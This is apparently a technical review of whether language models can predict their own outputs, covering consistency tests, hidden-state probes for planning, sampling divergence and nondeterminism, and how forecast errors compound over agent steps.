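To simulate itself, a model must also compute the same answer inside a question about itself as it gives when asked directly. Chen and colleagues tested a similar requirement, which they call compositional consistency. They generated 400 arithmetic expressions with up to five levels of nested parentheses and numbers up to 999. They asked models to solve each expression and every smaller expression inside it. They then replaced one smaller expression with the model's answer and asked again.

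For example, a model might be asked to compute (2 × 3) + (6 / 2) and, separately, 2 × 3. If it answers 6 to the second question, the replacement question is 6 + (6 / 2). The model counts as consistent if it answers the second question correctly and gives the same answer to the original and replacement questions.

The best models, GPT-4 and davinci-003, gave the same answer to the original expression and the replacement less than 50% of the time. In 90% of the inconsistent cases, the model had solved the smaller expression correctly. It could do that step separately, but its answer to the whole expression didn't reliably reflect the result.

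The researchers also asked models to translate questions about US geography into a formal query language, and checked whether the translation of a phrase reappeared in the translation of the whole question. Consistency was below 65%, even though this measure was more lenient. These failures are harder to attribute to the limits of a single pass, because a translation takes many tokens. A model might choose a different, equally sensible wording when it is given the whole question.

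The arithmetic failures may also have a simpler cause. Large multiplications were hard for these models, and a model that makes errors will often give different answers to equivalent questions. Chen and colleagues found that consistency rose roughly in line with correctness. Newer models should therefore be more consistent, at least on problems they can solve. In Greenblatt's tests, Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro correctly added uranium's atomic number and Euler's age at death in all 128 attempts, without written reasoning. But Opus 4.5 failed every time when asked to name the element whose atomic number is Euler's age at death plus the number of faces on a cube. These results measure accuracy rather than consistency, but they suggest that newer models still have the same weakness on harder problems.

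### Writing a draft before predicting

A model that can reason before it replies can get around the one-pass limit by writing out the behavior in its chain of thought and reading the property off the draft. To predict the hero's name in a 500-token story, it could write the story until the name appears, which may be in the first sentence, and then report it.

This works only if the draft resembles what the model would write when given the request directly. A random choice early in the story could lead to a different name, and the model might reason differently when asked about its own behavior. In the problem about Alex's weight, for example, GPT-5.5 skipped its long deliberation when it predicted its answer.

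Writing the draft also takes about as much computation as the behavior itself. For a story or a mathematics answer, it would usually be simpler and more accurate to run the model on the request, as Binder and colleagues acknowledge about their own tasks. Drafting makes more sense when the behavior would have consequences, because an agent can write a command in its reasoning without executing it. But the agent would have to guess how the computer system would respond, and a wrong guess could make the rest of the draft useless.

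Some behavior is too long for a model to draft in full before predicting it. In the experiments of Xu and colleagues, Qwen3 models wrote more than 10,000 characters of reasoning per problem, or roughly 2,500 tokens. To predict its final answer, a model might need to reproduce all of that reasoning, even though the answer is a single letter. The reasoning would fit within the 4,096 tokens that Zeng and colleagues allow by default, but a 4,096-token chain of thought would leave no room for the prediction. An agent that makes 70 tool calls and writes 300 tokens for each produces 21,000 tokens, about five times the limit. When the behavior exceeds the limit, the model has to summarize it, and the summary may omit the step that decides the outcome.

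A model may sometimes be able to predict the result of long reasoning without going through the reasoning. GPT-5.2 may have done this when it predicted its choices in ethical dilemmas relatively well, since Naphade and colleagues told it not to solve the dilemma before predicting. Many dilemmas probably have a predictable outcome, so a general sense of where careful reasoning leads may be enough to predict it.

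### Self-prediction with reasoning switched on

If the one-pass limit were the main obstacle, reasoning should greatly improve predictions of behavior short enough to draft, but the available results show no such general improvement. In Zeng and colleagues' benchmark, reasoning helped only some model families, and even leading models that could reason first barely beat the baseline when predicting features of their outputs. The limit can explain why models fail to predict long behavior when they answer immediately, but not why they still do poorly when they can reason first.

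One possible reason is that models often don't draft their answer even when they have room to. Claude Opus 4.7, for example, predicted its code from what most solutions would contain, though a draft might have shown that its own was different. An experiment could test this by comparing predictions that must include a full draft with predictions where the model reasons freely.

Blandfort and Pawar compared three frontier models with reasoning on and off. Reasoning hardly changed the models' general descriptions of their own tendencies. When the question included the test items, reasoning improved two of the three models' predictions of their own behavior, but their predictions of other models improved too. The models seem to have become better at judging how AI assistants respond to such items, which they can do without simulating their own answers. Estimating a rate over hundreds of prompts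 by drafting answers could also take hundreds of drafts.

Reasoning can also change the behavior that a model is supposed to predict. Blandfort and Pawar found that Claude Sonnet 5 answered a question based on the PropensityBench evaluation when reasoning was on, but refused it when reasoning was off. A prediction that is right for one setting can therefore be wrong for the other.

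## How far ahead a model's internal states carry information

Each layer of a language model produces a hidden state for every token, which is a list of numbers, usually several thousand. If the hidden states at the end of a prompt contain information about a later part of the answer, a model could in principle predict that part without simulating everything before it. Researchers use probes to look for such information.

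### What a probe can show

To train a probe, researchers run a model on many prompts, save a hidden state from each run, and label it with a fact about what the model went on to write, such as which animal appeared in its story. The probe, a small predictor, then learns to guess the label from the hidden state. The simplest kind, a linear probe, only takes weighted sums of the numbers in the hidden state. If the probe beats a suitable baseline on new prompts, the hidden states contain information about the later text.

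A model's internal states can carry information about later tokens even if the model hasn't planned them. Hanna and Ameisen (2026) give the example of a model that outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*. A probe could probably predict many of the later numbers, although the task requires no planning. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024) also warn in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* that probes overestimate the information in a model if they learn to do the task on their own. For example, a hidden state might record only that the prompt mentions a pond, and the probe might predict "frog" because it has learned that stories about ponds tend to feature frogs.

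A failed probe is also inconclusive, because the information may be present but the probe too simple to read it or trained on too few examples.

A model can predict its own output without having planned it. If its hidden states indicate that the animal it will mention is probably a frog, it could use them to predict "frog" correctly, even if those states play no part in choosing the animal. But when that information comes directly from the prompt, an outside predictor could use it too, so a successful probe is not evidence of privileged access.

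### The next few tokens

In *Future Lens*, Pal, Sun and colleagues (2023) tried to recover several upcoming tokens from a single hidden state of GPT-J-6B, a small open-weight model. For example, the model continues "Madison Square Garden is located in" with "New York City". The researchers took the hidden state at "in", transplanted it into a run on an unrelated prompt, and checked whether the model produced the same continuation. The method worked best when they optimized the second prompt to bring out this information.

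At the best layers, this method recovered the token after the next one about 48% of the time, compared with 20.1% for a baseline that used only token-pair statistics. For multi-token names, accuracy was 44% at one position beyond the next token, 42% at two and 37% at three. Results for other text were similar or slightly better.

This slow decline probably overstates how far ahead GPT-J's states carry information. When Pal and colleagues tested the later positions, they gave the model the correct tokens in between, so it had "New York" as well as the transplanted state when predicting "City", which is fairly easy to guess from those two words. They also tested only places where GPT-J had predicted the next token correctly, which favors predictable passages. Accuracy one position beyond the next token was 95% when the model was at least 90% confident in its next token, but 26% when its confidence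 was below 30%.

Probes that receive only the hidden state cannot predict as far ahead. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, trained linear probes on ordinary text from three newer models and counted a prediction as correct if the right token was among the probe's top five guesses. Accuracy fell steadily with distance. At eight tokens, it was no better than a baseline that used only token frequency, whichever layer they probed. They trained the probes on just 1,000 texts, so better probes might find more. But the result makes it unlikely that models routinely store the wording of their next few sentences in an easily readable form.

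### Preparation or by-product

A hidden state could contain information about later tokens for two reasons, which Wu and colleagues call pre-caching and breadcrumbs. In pre-caching, the model computes something now because it will be useful later, even if it doesn't help predict the next token. With breadcrumbs, the features that help predict the next token happen to help with later ones too. For example, representing that a text is about basketball helps a model predict the next word, and the same information helps it predict "court" ten words later.

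To measure pre-caching, Wu and colleagues trained a version of GPT-2 in which errors on later tokens could not influence what the model learned to compute at earlier ones, so training did not reward preparation. This model had a loss, or average prediction error, of 3.40, compared with 3.28 for a normally trained one. A model that couldn't use the hidden states of earlier tokens at all had a loss of 5.33. Preparation therefore accounted for only about 6% of the benefit that the normal model got from earlier states.

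Models can learn to prepare when a task requires it. On an artificial task that was nearly impossible without preparation, normal training led to less than a tenth of the error that the altered training did. Pre-caching also became more important as models grew, up to the largest Wu and colleagues tested (2.8 billion parameters), so it may matter more in today's much larger models. However, *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) reports that in Gemma 2, a newer model, predictions up to five tokens ahead relied more on features that help with the next token than on pre-cached ones.

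How far ahead the information reaches also depends on the kind of text. In *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025), models trained on sequences from a formal grammar mainly computed information about the next few tokens, while models trained to find paths also kept a lot of information about later steps. This is probably because the right first step on a path depends on where the path has to end, whereas a model can often start a grammatical sentence before settling how it ends.

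### Planned rhymes

Planning ahead also helps in writing a rhyming couplet, because the second line has to make sense and end in the right sound. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku follows the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". They looked for features, which are patterns of internal activity that correspond to concepts, and found that features for "rabbit" were already active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line.

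The researchers then changed these features to see whether the model used them. When they injected the feature for "rabbit" or "green" into 25 other poems, the model ended its line with the injected word 70% of the time and usually adapted the rest of the line to fit. They found features for planned words in only about half the poems they studied, though their tools may have missed some.

Hanna and Ameisen's definition of planning requires this kind of causal evidence. A model plans a word only if an internal representation of that word causes the model to write it later and also shapes the words leading up to it. They tested Qwen-3 models on sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the model has to write "an" if it is going to write "accountant". Of the five models whose internals they studied, only the largest, with 14 billion parameters, reliably wrote "an".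 Strengthening the features for the planned word also corrected many errors in the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, so these seem to have a weaker version of the same mechanism. But this planning spans only two words. When completing couplets, the larger Qwen-3 models rhymed correctly more than half the time but seldom planned far ahead.

Ma and Rui show that a probe can mislead without such a causal test. They studied couplets generated by Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 models, in which the rhyming word came on average eight tokens after the line break. In the largest model of each family, a probe at the line break predicted this word much better than probes on ordinary text did at the same distance. Ma and Rui then replaced the hidden state at the line break with one from a couplet that had a different rhyme. Up to 63% of the second lines took the new rhyme in Gemma-3-27B, but almost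 none did in Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B. Those two models had information about the rhyme at the line break but relied on the last word of the first line instead.

Smaller models from the same developers differ in a similar way. According to *What's the plan?* (2026), a feature for words that rhyme with "night" was active at the line break in Gemma2 9B, but the corresponding feature in Llama 3.1 8B was not.

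A model asked to predict the last word of its next line of verse may already have some of the information it needs. That word is easier to predict than the name of a detective who first appears 400 words into a story, because it is only a few tokens away and the rhyme rules out most alternatives.

### Reading a whole response from its prompt

In *Emergent Response Planning in LLM*, Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained probes on hidden states from the prompt to predict six properties of the full response the model would write: its length, the number of reasoning steps, a story's animal character, the final answer to a multiple-choice question, whether that answer would be correct, and whether the model would judge a statement correctly. The main experiments used models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, which always generated the most likely next token.

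For the models fine-tuned to follow instructions, the predicted lengths and numbers of steps correlated strongly with the real ones. Probes for the other four properties beat random guessing. They still worked, though usually less well, on datasets they had not been trained on. Within a model family, the larger models' hidden states generally predicted these properties better.

These predictions didn't always reach far ahead. In the animal task, the model received the first sentence of a story and wrote one more. One example begins "As Dependable was cruising down the highway, a chatty parrot", so the animal is the tenth word. In the multiple-choice task, the model explained its choice in one short sentence before giving it. Many of the items were common-sense questions, such as where someone should go to be around people, which a model could probably answer immediately.

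In the appendix, Dong and colleagues also describe extra examples they made by cutting responses off several tokens before the revealing word and saving the hidden state there. These examples apparently went into both the training and test data, so some of the reported accuracy may come from states much closer to the answer than the end of the prompt is.

Dong and colleagues also applied their probes at evenly spaced points in the response to predict the animal and whether the answer would be correct. The probes' accuracy started high, fell in the middle and recovered near the end. They suggest that the model begins with an overall plan, then concentrates on local wording, and that the outcome becomes clearer again as the text accumulates.

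The dip could also come from the probes. If they were trained mostly on states from the end of the prompt and from shortly before the revealing word, they would work worse in between, where the states may encode the same information differently. Training a separate probe for each point would show whether the information really fades.

### Reading an answer during long reasoning

Xu and colleagues probed models' hidden states during long reasoning. Separate probes predicted the final answer, the next eight tokens and the total length of the reasoning. Their method, Tele-Lens, transforms a hidden state with a small trained network. For tokens and answers, the model's own output layer then converts the result into probabilities.

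They applied this to 12 tasks and two models, Qwen3-32B and a 7-billion-parameter model that Xu and colleagues had trained on the tasks with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers. The smaller model wrote about an eighth as much reasoning as Qwen3-32B, in a more regular style, so they treated its horizon as an upper bound for these tasks.

In the parity task, the even-or-odd counting problem, the model goes through the list one digit at a time. Just after it counted the second-to-last digit, the probe for the final answer was 51% accurate for both models, about the same as a coin flip. Just after the last digit, the probe was 97% accurate for the smaller model and 94% for Qwen3-32B.

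The running count alone often doesn't determine the answer, because the target digit can be common. In one example from the paper, it makes up 18 of 41 digits. But the last digit was already in the prompt, so a model computing one step ahead could have combined it with the count. The probe showed no sign that it did. In another task, where the model follows arrows to find out whether one point leads to another, the answer also became readable only after the reasoning had traced a complete path or loop.

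For questions about common sense and general knowledge, by contrast, the answers were partly readable within the first few tokens of reasoning. On almost all tasks, however, the early reading was less accurate than the model's answer when it had to reply without reasoning. Xu and colleagues conclude that the early reading reflects a rough impression of the answer rather than a plan for reaching it.

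This early information can still be useful. When the probe's confidence was very high after five tokens, Xu and colleagues stopped the reasoning and had the model answer immediately. With their stricter setting, they stopped Qwen3-32B's reasoning early on 16.2% of the common-sense questions and none of the parity problems. Average accuracy over all 12 tasks fell by only 0.03 percentage points.

The wording of the reasoning was harder to predict. For the smaller model, the probe's top five guesses included the correct token more than half the time for the next two tokens, and accuracy then generally declined up to the eighth. It declined less on tasks such as parity, where the reasoning repeats a fixed pattern. Qwen3-32B, with its longer and less regular reasoning, was less predictable on every task.

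### Length as a misleading case

Probes on early hidden states were mostly poor at predicting how long the reasoning would be. For the smaller model, the two exceptions were parity and finding the largest sum of non-neighboring numbers in a list. In both tasks, the model works through its input item by item, so a longer list leads to longer reasoning. A probe can therefore succeed by detecting the length of the list, which is visible in the prompt.

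In the task with arrows, the length of the reasoning depends on how far apart the two points are along the path rather than on how many arrows the prompt contains. To predict that length, the model would have to follow most of the path in advance. The probe failed on this task, although the written reasoning was just as regular.

A similar shortcut may explain some of Dong and colleagues' success in predicting response length. A question about why oceans matter to the global ecosystem calls for a longer answer than a request for a date, and a mathematics problem with more conditions usually takes more steps. A probe could learn these patterns from the prompt without any information about the particular response. Comparing the probe with a predictor given only the prompt's text would show how much the hidden states add.

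The two studies are therefore more compatible than their conclusions suggest. Both found that probes could read answers to common-sense questions early, and both used the CommonsenseQA dataset to test this. They differ mainly in how much computation the model must do after the prompt to determine the property being predicted. Dong and colleagues studied short explanations and solutions of at most eight steps, while many of the tasks in the Tele-Lens study require a long series of dependent steps, which a model often can't complete in one forward pass. A hidden state can indicate the likely answer to an easy question, or that a response will be long, without containing the result of a calculation the model has yet to do.

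### When the model cannot report what a probe can read

Even when a hidden state contains information about the response, the model may be unable to report it. Dong and colleagues asked the instruction-following models to estimate the length of their answer in tokens and then write it. Because the base models had no training in following instructions, the researchers gave them examples with the correct lengths instead. They compared the estimates with the lengths of responses from earlier runs.

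The base models' estimates had almost no correlation with the real lengths. Most of the instruction-following models did only slightly better, and all of them did far worse than the probes. Unfamiliarity with tokens as a unit can't fully explain this, because the measure was Spearman correlation, which depends only on ranking. A model that always guessed half the true length would have scored perfectly.

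Dong and colleagues interpret the gap as a lack of self-awareness. At least some of the hidden-state information that would help with self-prediction does seem to be missing from the models' reports. But the comparison favors the probes, which learned from many labeled examples of the model's own responses, while the instruction-following models had none. A probe can learn that a certain pattern in the hidden state usually means a 300-token answer, but a model without those examples has had little training to connect that pattern with the number 300.

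Asking for an estimate may also have changed the behavior. A model that has written "200" may fit its answer to that number, or may answer more briefly because the prompt mentions length. The researchers scored the estimate against a response to a prompt that didn't ask for one, so an estimate could be accurate for the answer that followed it and still count as wrong.

Dong and colleagues found that information about response length was easiest to read in the middle layers and partly faded toward the last ones. This doesn't obviously prevent a model from reporting the length, because when it writes its estimate, the upper half of its layers can still use what the middle layers computed for the prompt. The model may just never have learned to do so.

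Larger and newer models don't necessarily predict the length of their own responses well either. Zeng and colleagues found that leading models poorly predicted features of their responses, including length. Without probes of the same models' internal states, we can't tell how much of this failure comes from models lacking the information and how much comes from reporting it poorly.

Training can help more when a model's internal states already carry the information and the model only fails to report it. The training that improved GPT-4o's predictions of its short answers might also teach a model to estimate the length of its responses. It would probably do little for the parity problem, where the probes found no sign of the answer until the model had counted the last digit.

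## How chance makes long outputs diverge

A model can fail to predict its own output because it lacks self-knowledge, or because the output depends on random choices that nobody could predict. A model that samples its words might call the detective in a story Miller in one run and Reyes in the next. No probe could read the name from the model's internal states at the end of the prompt, because the software has not yet randomly selected it. At that point, the model could know at most how likely each name is.

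### The ceiling on predicting exact text

Suppose an output has n branch points, where the model could continue in more than one way, and every other token is certain. At each branch point, the most likely option has probability p, whatever the model wrote before. A predictor that knows all these probabilities can do no better than guess the most likely option every time. It predicts the whole output correctly only if the model picks that option at all n branch points, which has probability p<sup>n</sup>. If p is 0.95, this probability is about 36% for 20 branch points and 0.6% for 100. Even if p is 0.99, it is only about 37% for 100.

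In practice, p varies from one branch point to the next, and the ceiling is the probability of the single most likely text. That text doesn't always start with the most likely first word. Suppose a model refuses a request 40% of the time, always with the same sentence, and otherwise writes one of ten equally likely stories. Each story has a probability of 6%, so the best guess at the exact text is the refusal, although the model usually complies.

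Real outputs contain many branch points. *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) measured the uncertainty of over a million tokens that Qwen3-8B wrote while solving competition mathematics problems. About half of the tokens were almost certain, but a fifth were, by the paper's measure, at least as uncertain as a 60–40 choice between two tokens. At that rate, a 500-token chain of thought would contain about 100 such choices.

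*LLM Probability Concentration* (Yang, Li and Holtzman, 2025) expresses the same uncertainty as a branching factor, the effective number of plausible next tokens at each step. It was 1.23 for one reasoning model answering science and mathematics questions. Even a factor this small would give a 100-token passage about a billion plausible versions (1.23^100).

The branching factor usually falls as a text gets longer, so p tends to rise, which makes exact prediction slightly easier than it would be if p were constant. But the later tokens are predictable mainly from the earlier ones, which a model predicting from the prompt alone hasn't seen. Unexpected context also raises the branching factor. When Yang and colleagues gave models environment feedback that invalidated part of their plan, the next step was less predictable than after feedback that everything was going as expected.

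### The tokens that decide the rest

Most branch points probably affect only the wording. According to *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning* (2025), fewer than 10% of high-uncertainty tokens help plan the solution, and many of the others just vary the phrasing. To find out which choices matter, researchers rerun the model many times from a point inside a finished output and compare the results.

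In *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) looked for forking tokens, where a different choice would lead to a very different outcome. At every position in GPT-3.5's answers, they substituted each alternative token that had a probability of at least 5% and sampled 30 continuations from each.

In one question, the model had to identify an actress born on June 19, 1972. For the first 33 tokens of its reasoning, the most likely final answer was Robin Tunney, which was correct. The model then wrote "Mia Sara", and nearly all continuations from there ended with that answer. Some shifts were harder to explain. In a mathematics problem, the most likely answer was either $3,528 or $504, depending on whether the model wrote an opening parenthesis or a word after "weekly consumption".

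The researchers found at least one fork, an abrupt change in the likely outcome, in 63% of problems about joining the last letters of names, 43% of general exam questions and 27% of school mathematics problems. The share was only 7% for short stories, but each story had to end with one of two given sentences, so the result doesn't show that open-ended stories rarely fork. The method may also exaggerate some changes because it weights the 30 sampled continuations by their probability, which could let one or two dominate the estimate.

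In the later paper *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) resampled whole sentences in 20 chains of thought, averaging 144 sentences each, from a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model. They generated 100 continuations from each sentence position and checked how the final answers changed when the model wrote a sentence with a different meaning. Sentences that set out a plan or reconsidered an earlier step had the largest effects. Calculations mattered less, probably because an earlier plan had often made them inevitable. They used only problems that the model solved between 25% and 75% of the time, so forks are likely to be rarer in ordinary use.

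In one example from *Fork Where the Model Changes Its Mind* (2026), the chance of a correct answer moved by at least 25 percentage points at only eight of 128 line breaks. Some of those eight shifts may be noise, because each estimate used only 16 continuations. Changing a sentence may also have no lasting effect. *Thought Branches* (2025) reports that models often bring back the content of a removed sentence later in their reasoning.

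If only a few forks decide a property of the output, the highest possible accuracy in predicting that property can be much higher than in predicting the exact text. Suppose a single fork sends 60% of runs to one answer and 40% to another, and the other forks affect only the wording. The best guess at the answer is then right 60% of the time, whether the reasoning has 100 tokens or 10,000.

### Why runs differ at temperature 0

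Setting the temperature to 0 removes the random draw, but server load can still change the order of the arithmetic and therefore the rounding. With three significant digits, for example, adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100.4, which rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and adding that to 100 gives 100.8, which rounds to 101.

*The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that runs can differ in this way even if the computation is perfectly repeatable for any given batch, the group of requests that a server processes together. The differences in the tokens' probabilities are tiny and usually harmless. But if the two likeliest tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks. That token then becomes part of the input for all later tokens, so the two runs can diverge further.

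In an example from *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), Qwen3-8B produced the same output for a prompt processed alone, in a batch of 32 and in a batch of 128. In a batch of eight, the output differed from token 58 onward. Larger batches therefore don't necessarily cause more divergence.

How often outputs diverge depends heavily on numerical precision. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* found that over 90% of a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model's answers to mathematics problems diverged across computing setups with a common 16-bit number format, but only 2.2% did with a 32-bit format. Developers can also fix the order of the arithmetic, but this slows the model by about 34% on average, according to LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025).

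Small differences between an agent's runs can lead to opposite outcomes. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) collected 60,000 runs of coding agents on 500 software problems. For one model, two runs first differed at a median of token 5 at its recommended temperature and token 56 at temperature 0, both within the first 1% of the run. Overall scores varied about as much between repetitions at temperature 0 as at the recommended settings.

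In one pair of runs at temperature 0, an agent had to change how the web framework Django splits lists into pages. The two runs produced the same first 93 tokens. One then continued with "Let me search for the Paginator class" and the other with "Let me check the Django source code". The first run searched a single file, inserted its code in the wrong place and failed. The other searched the whole directory, found the right place and succeeded.

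Token 94 may not have decided the outcome, because the runs could have diverged again later. *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (2026) describes a similar pair, in which an agent fixed a bug after reading a test file but failed after reading the documentation instead, and warns that a single pair can't establish the effect of one action. Running the Django agent many times from each of the two phrases would show how much the choice of phrase mattered.

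Bjarnason and colleagues found that agents often solved a problem on some attempts and failed on others. One agent solved 34.4% of the problems on an average attempt. In five attempts, it solved 52.9% at least once but only 15.5% every time, so its results were mixed on about 37% of the problems. A good predictor could estimate the success rate on these problems, but no predictor could reliably identify which attempts would succeed.

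### Whether longer runs are less consistent

*The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema et al., 2026) measures how a model's inconsistency changes with the length of its reasoning and the number of actions it takes. It divides the model's error into bias, which is the same in every run, and variance, which differs between runs. On a multiple-choice question, a model's error is all bias if it always picks the same wrong option, but much of it is variance if the model picks a different option each time.

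In tests that ran Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and Qwen3 models at least 30 times on most questions and tasks, variance accounted for a larger share of the error on questions that took more reasoning and on coding tasks that took more actions. *SaaS-Bench* (2026) similarly found that the results of agents operating office software varied most on complex tasks involving several applications.

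Harder questions also take more reasoning, so difficulty could explain this trend. To control for it, Hägele and colleagues split the answers to each question at the median amount of reasoning, and the runs of each coding task at the median number of actions. Variance made up a larger share of the error in the longer half, although accuracy was similar in both halves. This is better evidence that length and inconsistency are linked, but it doesn't show that length causes inconsistency, because a model may reason for longer in runs where it has already become confused. When the researchers gave models a larger reasoning budget, the share of error due to variance fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4.

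Yang and colleagues found that models trained to reason at length were more consistent than similar models that weren't. When they repeatedly sampled answers to science and mathematics questions, the standard deviation of the score was 14.3 for a 70-billion-parameter reasoning model and 16.4 for its ordinary counterpart. The two findings are compatible, since training a model to reason may make its answers more consistent overall while its longest chains of thought still tend to occur where it is least consistent.

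### Properties that average out

As an output grows longer, its exact text becomes almost impossible to predict, but some properties, such as the word count, become easier to estimate relative to its length. Suppose a text has n paragraphs, whose lengths are independent and average 100 words with a standard deviation of 30. The expected total is 100n words. Variances of independent quantities add, so the standard deviation of the total is 30√n words, or 0.3/√n of the expected total. This is 30% for one paragraph, 6% for 25 and 3% for 100.

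Chance variation doesn't average out over a longer text if one early choice affects everything after it. Suppose the first sentence commits the model to paragraphs of either about 60 words or about 140, with equal probability. A text of 100 paragraphs will then have about 6,000 or 14,000 words, so a forecast of 10,000 will be off by about 40% either way. With 1,000 paragraphs and a forecast of 100,000 words, the error is still about 40%. An agent's token use can vary for the same reason.

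*Slaves to the Law of Large Numbers* (2024) shows that the average improbability of a long text's tokens, measured on a logarithmic scale, is almost always close to the average uncertainty of the model's choices along that text. But that average uncertainty depends on how the text develops. A story that turns into a list of numbers may have a different average from one that becomes a poem, so the result doesn't let anyone predict the average from the prompt alone.

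Coarse properties can be less predictable than detailed ones. According to *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), agents chose similar types of actions from run to run but varied the order, and their final results were less consistent than either. Whether a run succeeds is a very coarse property, but a single wrong edit can change it.

### When the end of long reasoning is foreseeable

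Averaging many runs also makes a target more predictable. Hägele and colleagues found that averaging E answers from o4-mini reduced the variance in proportion to 1/E, as theory predicts. Naphade and colleagues used an averaged target in their dilemma experiment, taking the mean of the probabilities a model gave for two actions over ten chains of thought. GPT-5.2's predictions came closer to this average than its immediate answers did. The ten chains could differ in almost every sentence and still lead to similar conclusions.

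Naphade and colleagues tried to exclude dilemmas with an obvious answer. They generated 750 and kept the 196 on which three other models strongly disagreed. But models can disagree with one another even when each gives the same answer every time. GPT-5.2 may have consistently reached one conclusion on a dilemma that divided the others, which would make its conclusion easier to predict.

A more serious objection is that telling a model it is about to reason step by step may make it weigh the dilemma more thoroughly than asking it for an immediate choice. Its answer would then be closer to the reasoned one even if it had no information about how it reasons. The appendix gives two versions of the prompt for immediate answers, and only one includes an instruction to think carefully.

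The researchers' analysis of another model, Qwen3-32B, gives this objection some support. When they asked for a prediction, the model spread its attention over more of the words in the prompt at one of its later layers. Copying this pattern into a run where they asked for an immediate answer reproduced 23.9% of the difference between the two responses. Naphade and colleagues suggest that the wider attention leads the model to analyze the dilemma more carefully, as written reasoning would. If so, the model may have come closer to its reasoned answer by solving the dilemma better, without predicting its own behavior.

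Whether a model predicts its conclusion through self-knowledge or just by answering more carefully may not matter to someone who only wants to know the conclusion in advance. To test for self-knowledge, researchers could add a prompt that asks the model to consider both sides carefully and answer immediately, but doesn't mention the reasoning it would do later. The test would be most useful on dilemmas where GPT-5.2's reasoning reliably leads it to an unusual conclusion. If GPT-5.2 predicted those conclusions but didn't reach them with the added prompt, greater care alone probably wouldn't explain its predictions.

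## Forecasting what the environment will do in response

When GPT-5.2 predicted its choice in a dilemma, the prompt already contained the whole dilemma. To forecast the result of several actions, an agent has to predict its first action, the environment's response, its next action given that response, and so on until the task ends.

Let h<sub>t</sub> stand for everything the agent has seen and done before step t, a<sub>t</sub> for its next action, and o<sub>t</sub> for the environment's response. The probability of a particular trajectory is the product, over all steps, of

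P(a<sub>t</sub> | h<sub>t</sub>) × P(o<sub>t</sub> | h<sub>t</sub>, a<sub>t</sub>).

The first factor describes the agent and the second describes the environment, so a forecast can be wrong about either one. Estimating the second factor requires a world model, which is the ability to predict how the environment will respond to an action.

After either error, an agent predicts every later step from the wrong situation. If it wrongly predicts that a settings file exists, it will go on to predict how it would edit that file, and being able to predict its own edits perfectly won't help. If it wrongly predicts that it will search a directory, accurately predicting what the search would find won't help either.

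### A five-step repair

Suppose a coding agent has to fix a function that misreads dates. It expects to open the file, run the failing test, edit the function, rerun the test, and run the full test suite. Before starting, it forecasts the chance that the full suite will pass.

The agent expects the second command to show that the function returned the wrong date. On 20% of machines, however, a package is missing, so the command returns an error and the test never runs. On the other 80%, the agent's repair passes the suite 90% of the time. When the package is missing, the agent installs it half the time and then passes the suite 60% of the time. The other half of the time, it rewrites the code to avoid the package, which often breaks other functions, and it passes only 10% of the time. Its chance of success is therefore 35% after the error message and 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 35% = 79% before starting.

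| What the agent gets wrong | Forecast before starting | Forecast after seeing the error message |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 79% | 35% |
| The world: it overlooks the possible missing package | 90% | 35% |
| Itself: it assumes it would always install the package | 84% | 60% |
| Both | 90% | 60% |

An agent that makes both errors gives the same initial forecast as one that only overlooks the package. Its error about itself has no effect until the message appears, because the agent had never considered how it would respond.

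Models are good at predicting some of the responses a coding agent gets. In *Demystifying Errors in LLM Reasoning Traces* (2025), four reasoning models predicted the results of short programs with 85% to 98% accuracy. *Self-Execution Simulation Improves Coding Models* (2026) reports that models can also learn to simulate their own code step by step. But although a model can work out what a function returns by reading it, other responses depend on facts that the code alone doesn't reveal, such as which packages a machine has. Long runs add another difficulty because, as *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) points out, predicting each new response requires keeping track of all the earlier ones.

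### How fast errors can compound

Imitation learning, which trains a program to copy an expert's actions, offers a way to analyze the errors an agent makes when it predicts its own actions. Here the agent is the expert and its prediction is the copy.

A classic 2010 result from Ross and Bagnell, as restated in *Provably Breaking the Quadratic Error Compounding Barrier in Imitation Learning, Optimally* (2021), is that a copy that picks the wrong action with probability ε can do worse than the expert by up to a constant times εH² over H steps. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) explains where the square comes from. The chance that the first error comes at step t is ε(1−ε)<sup>t−1</sup>, and a copy that is completely lost from then on loses all H − t + 1 remaining steps. Summed over all t, the expected loss is at most εH(H+1)/2. With a 1% error rate, this bound is 0.55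 steps for a 10-step task and 2.1 steps for a 20-step task, so doubling the length roughly quadruples it.

In this bound, ε is measured in the situations the expert reaches, and the bound holds even for a copy that never recovers from a mistake. The 2020 paper also proves that, without further assumptions, no algorithm can avoid quadratic growth in the worst case, even if the expert always acts the same way in the same situation.

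The squared growth comes from counting lost steps. A forecast of success concerns a single outcome, so its error grows at most linearly with the number of steps. Suppose that in the situations real runs reach, the agent puts an average of 1% of its probability on the wrong actions and 3% on the wrong responses at each step. Its forecast of success can then be off by at most 4 percentage points per step, which is 20 points over five steps and 80 points over 20 steps. Beyond 25 steps, the bound exceeds 100 points and no longer limits the error. The real error can be much smaller. In the repair example, overlooking the missing package misplaces 20% of the probability at one step but raises the forecast by only 11 points, because some runs succeed without the package and some fail with it.

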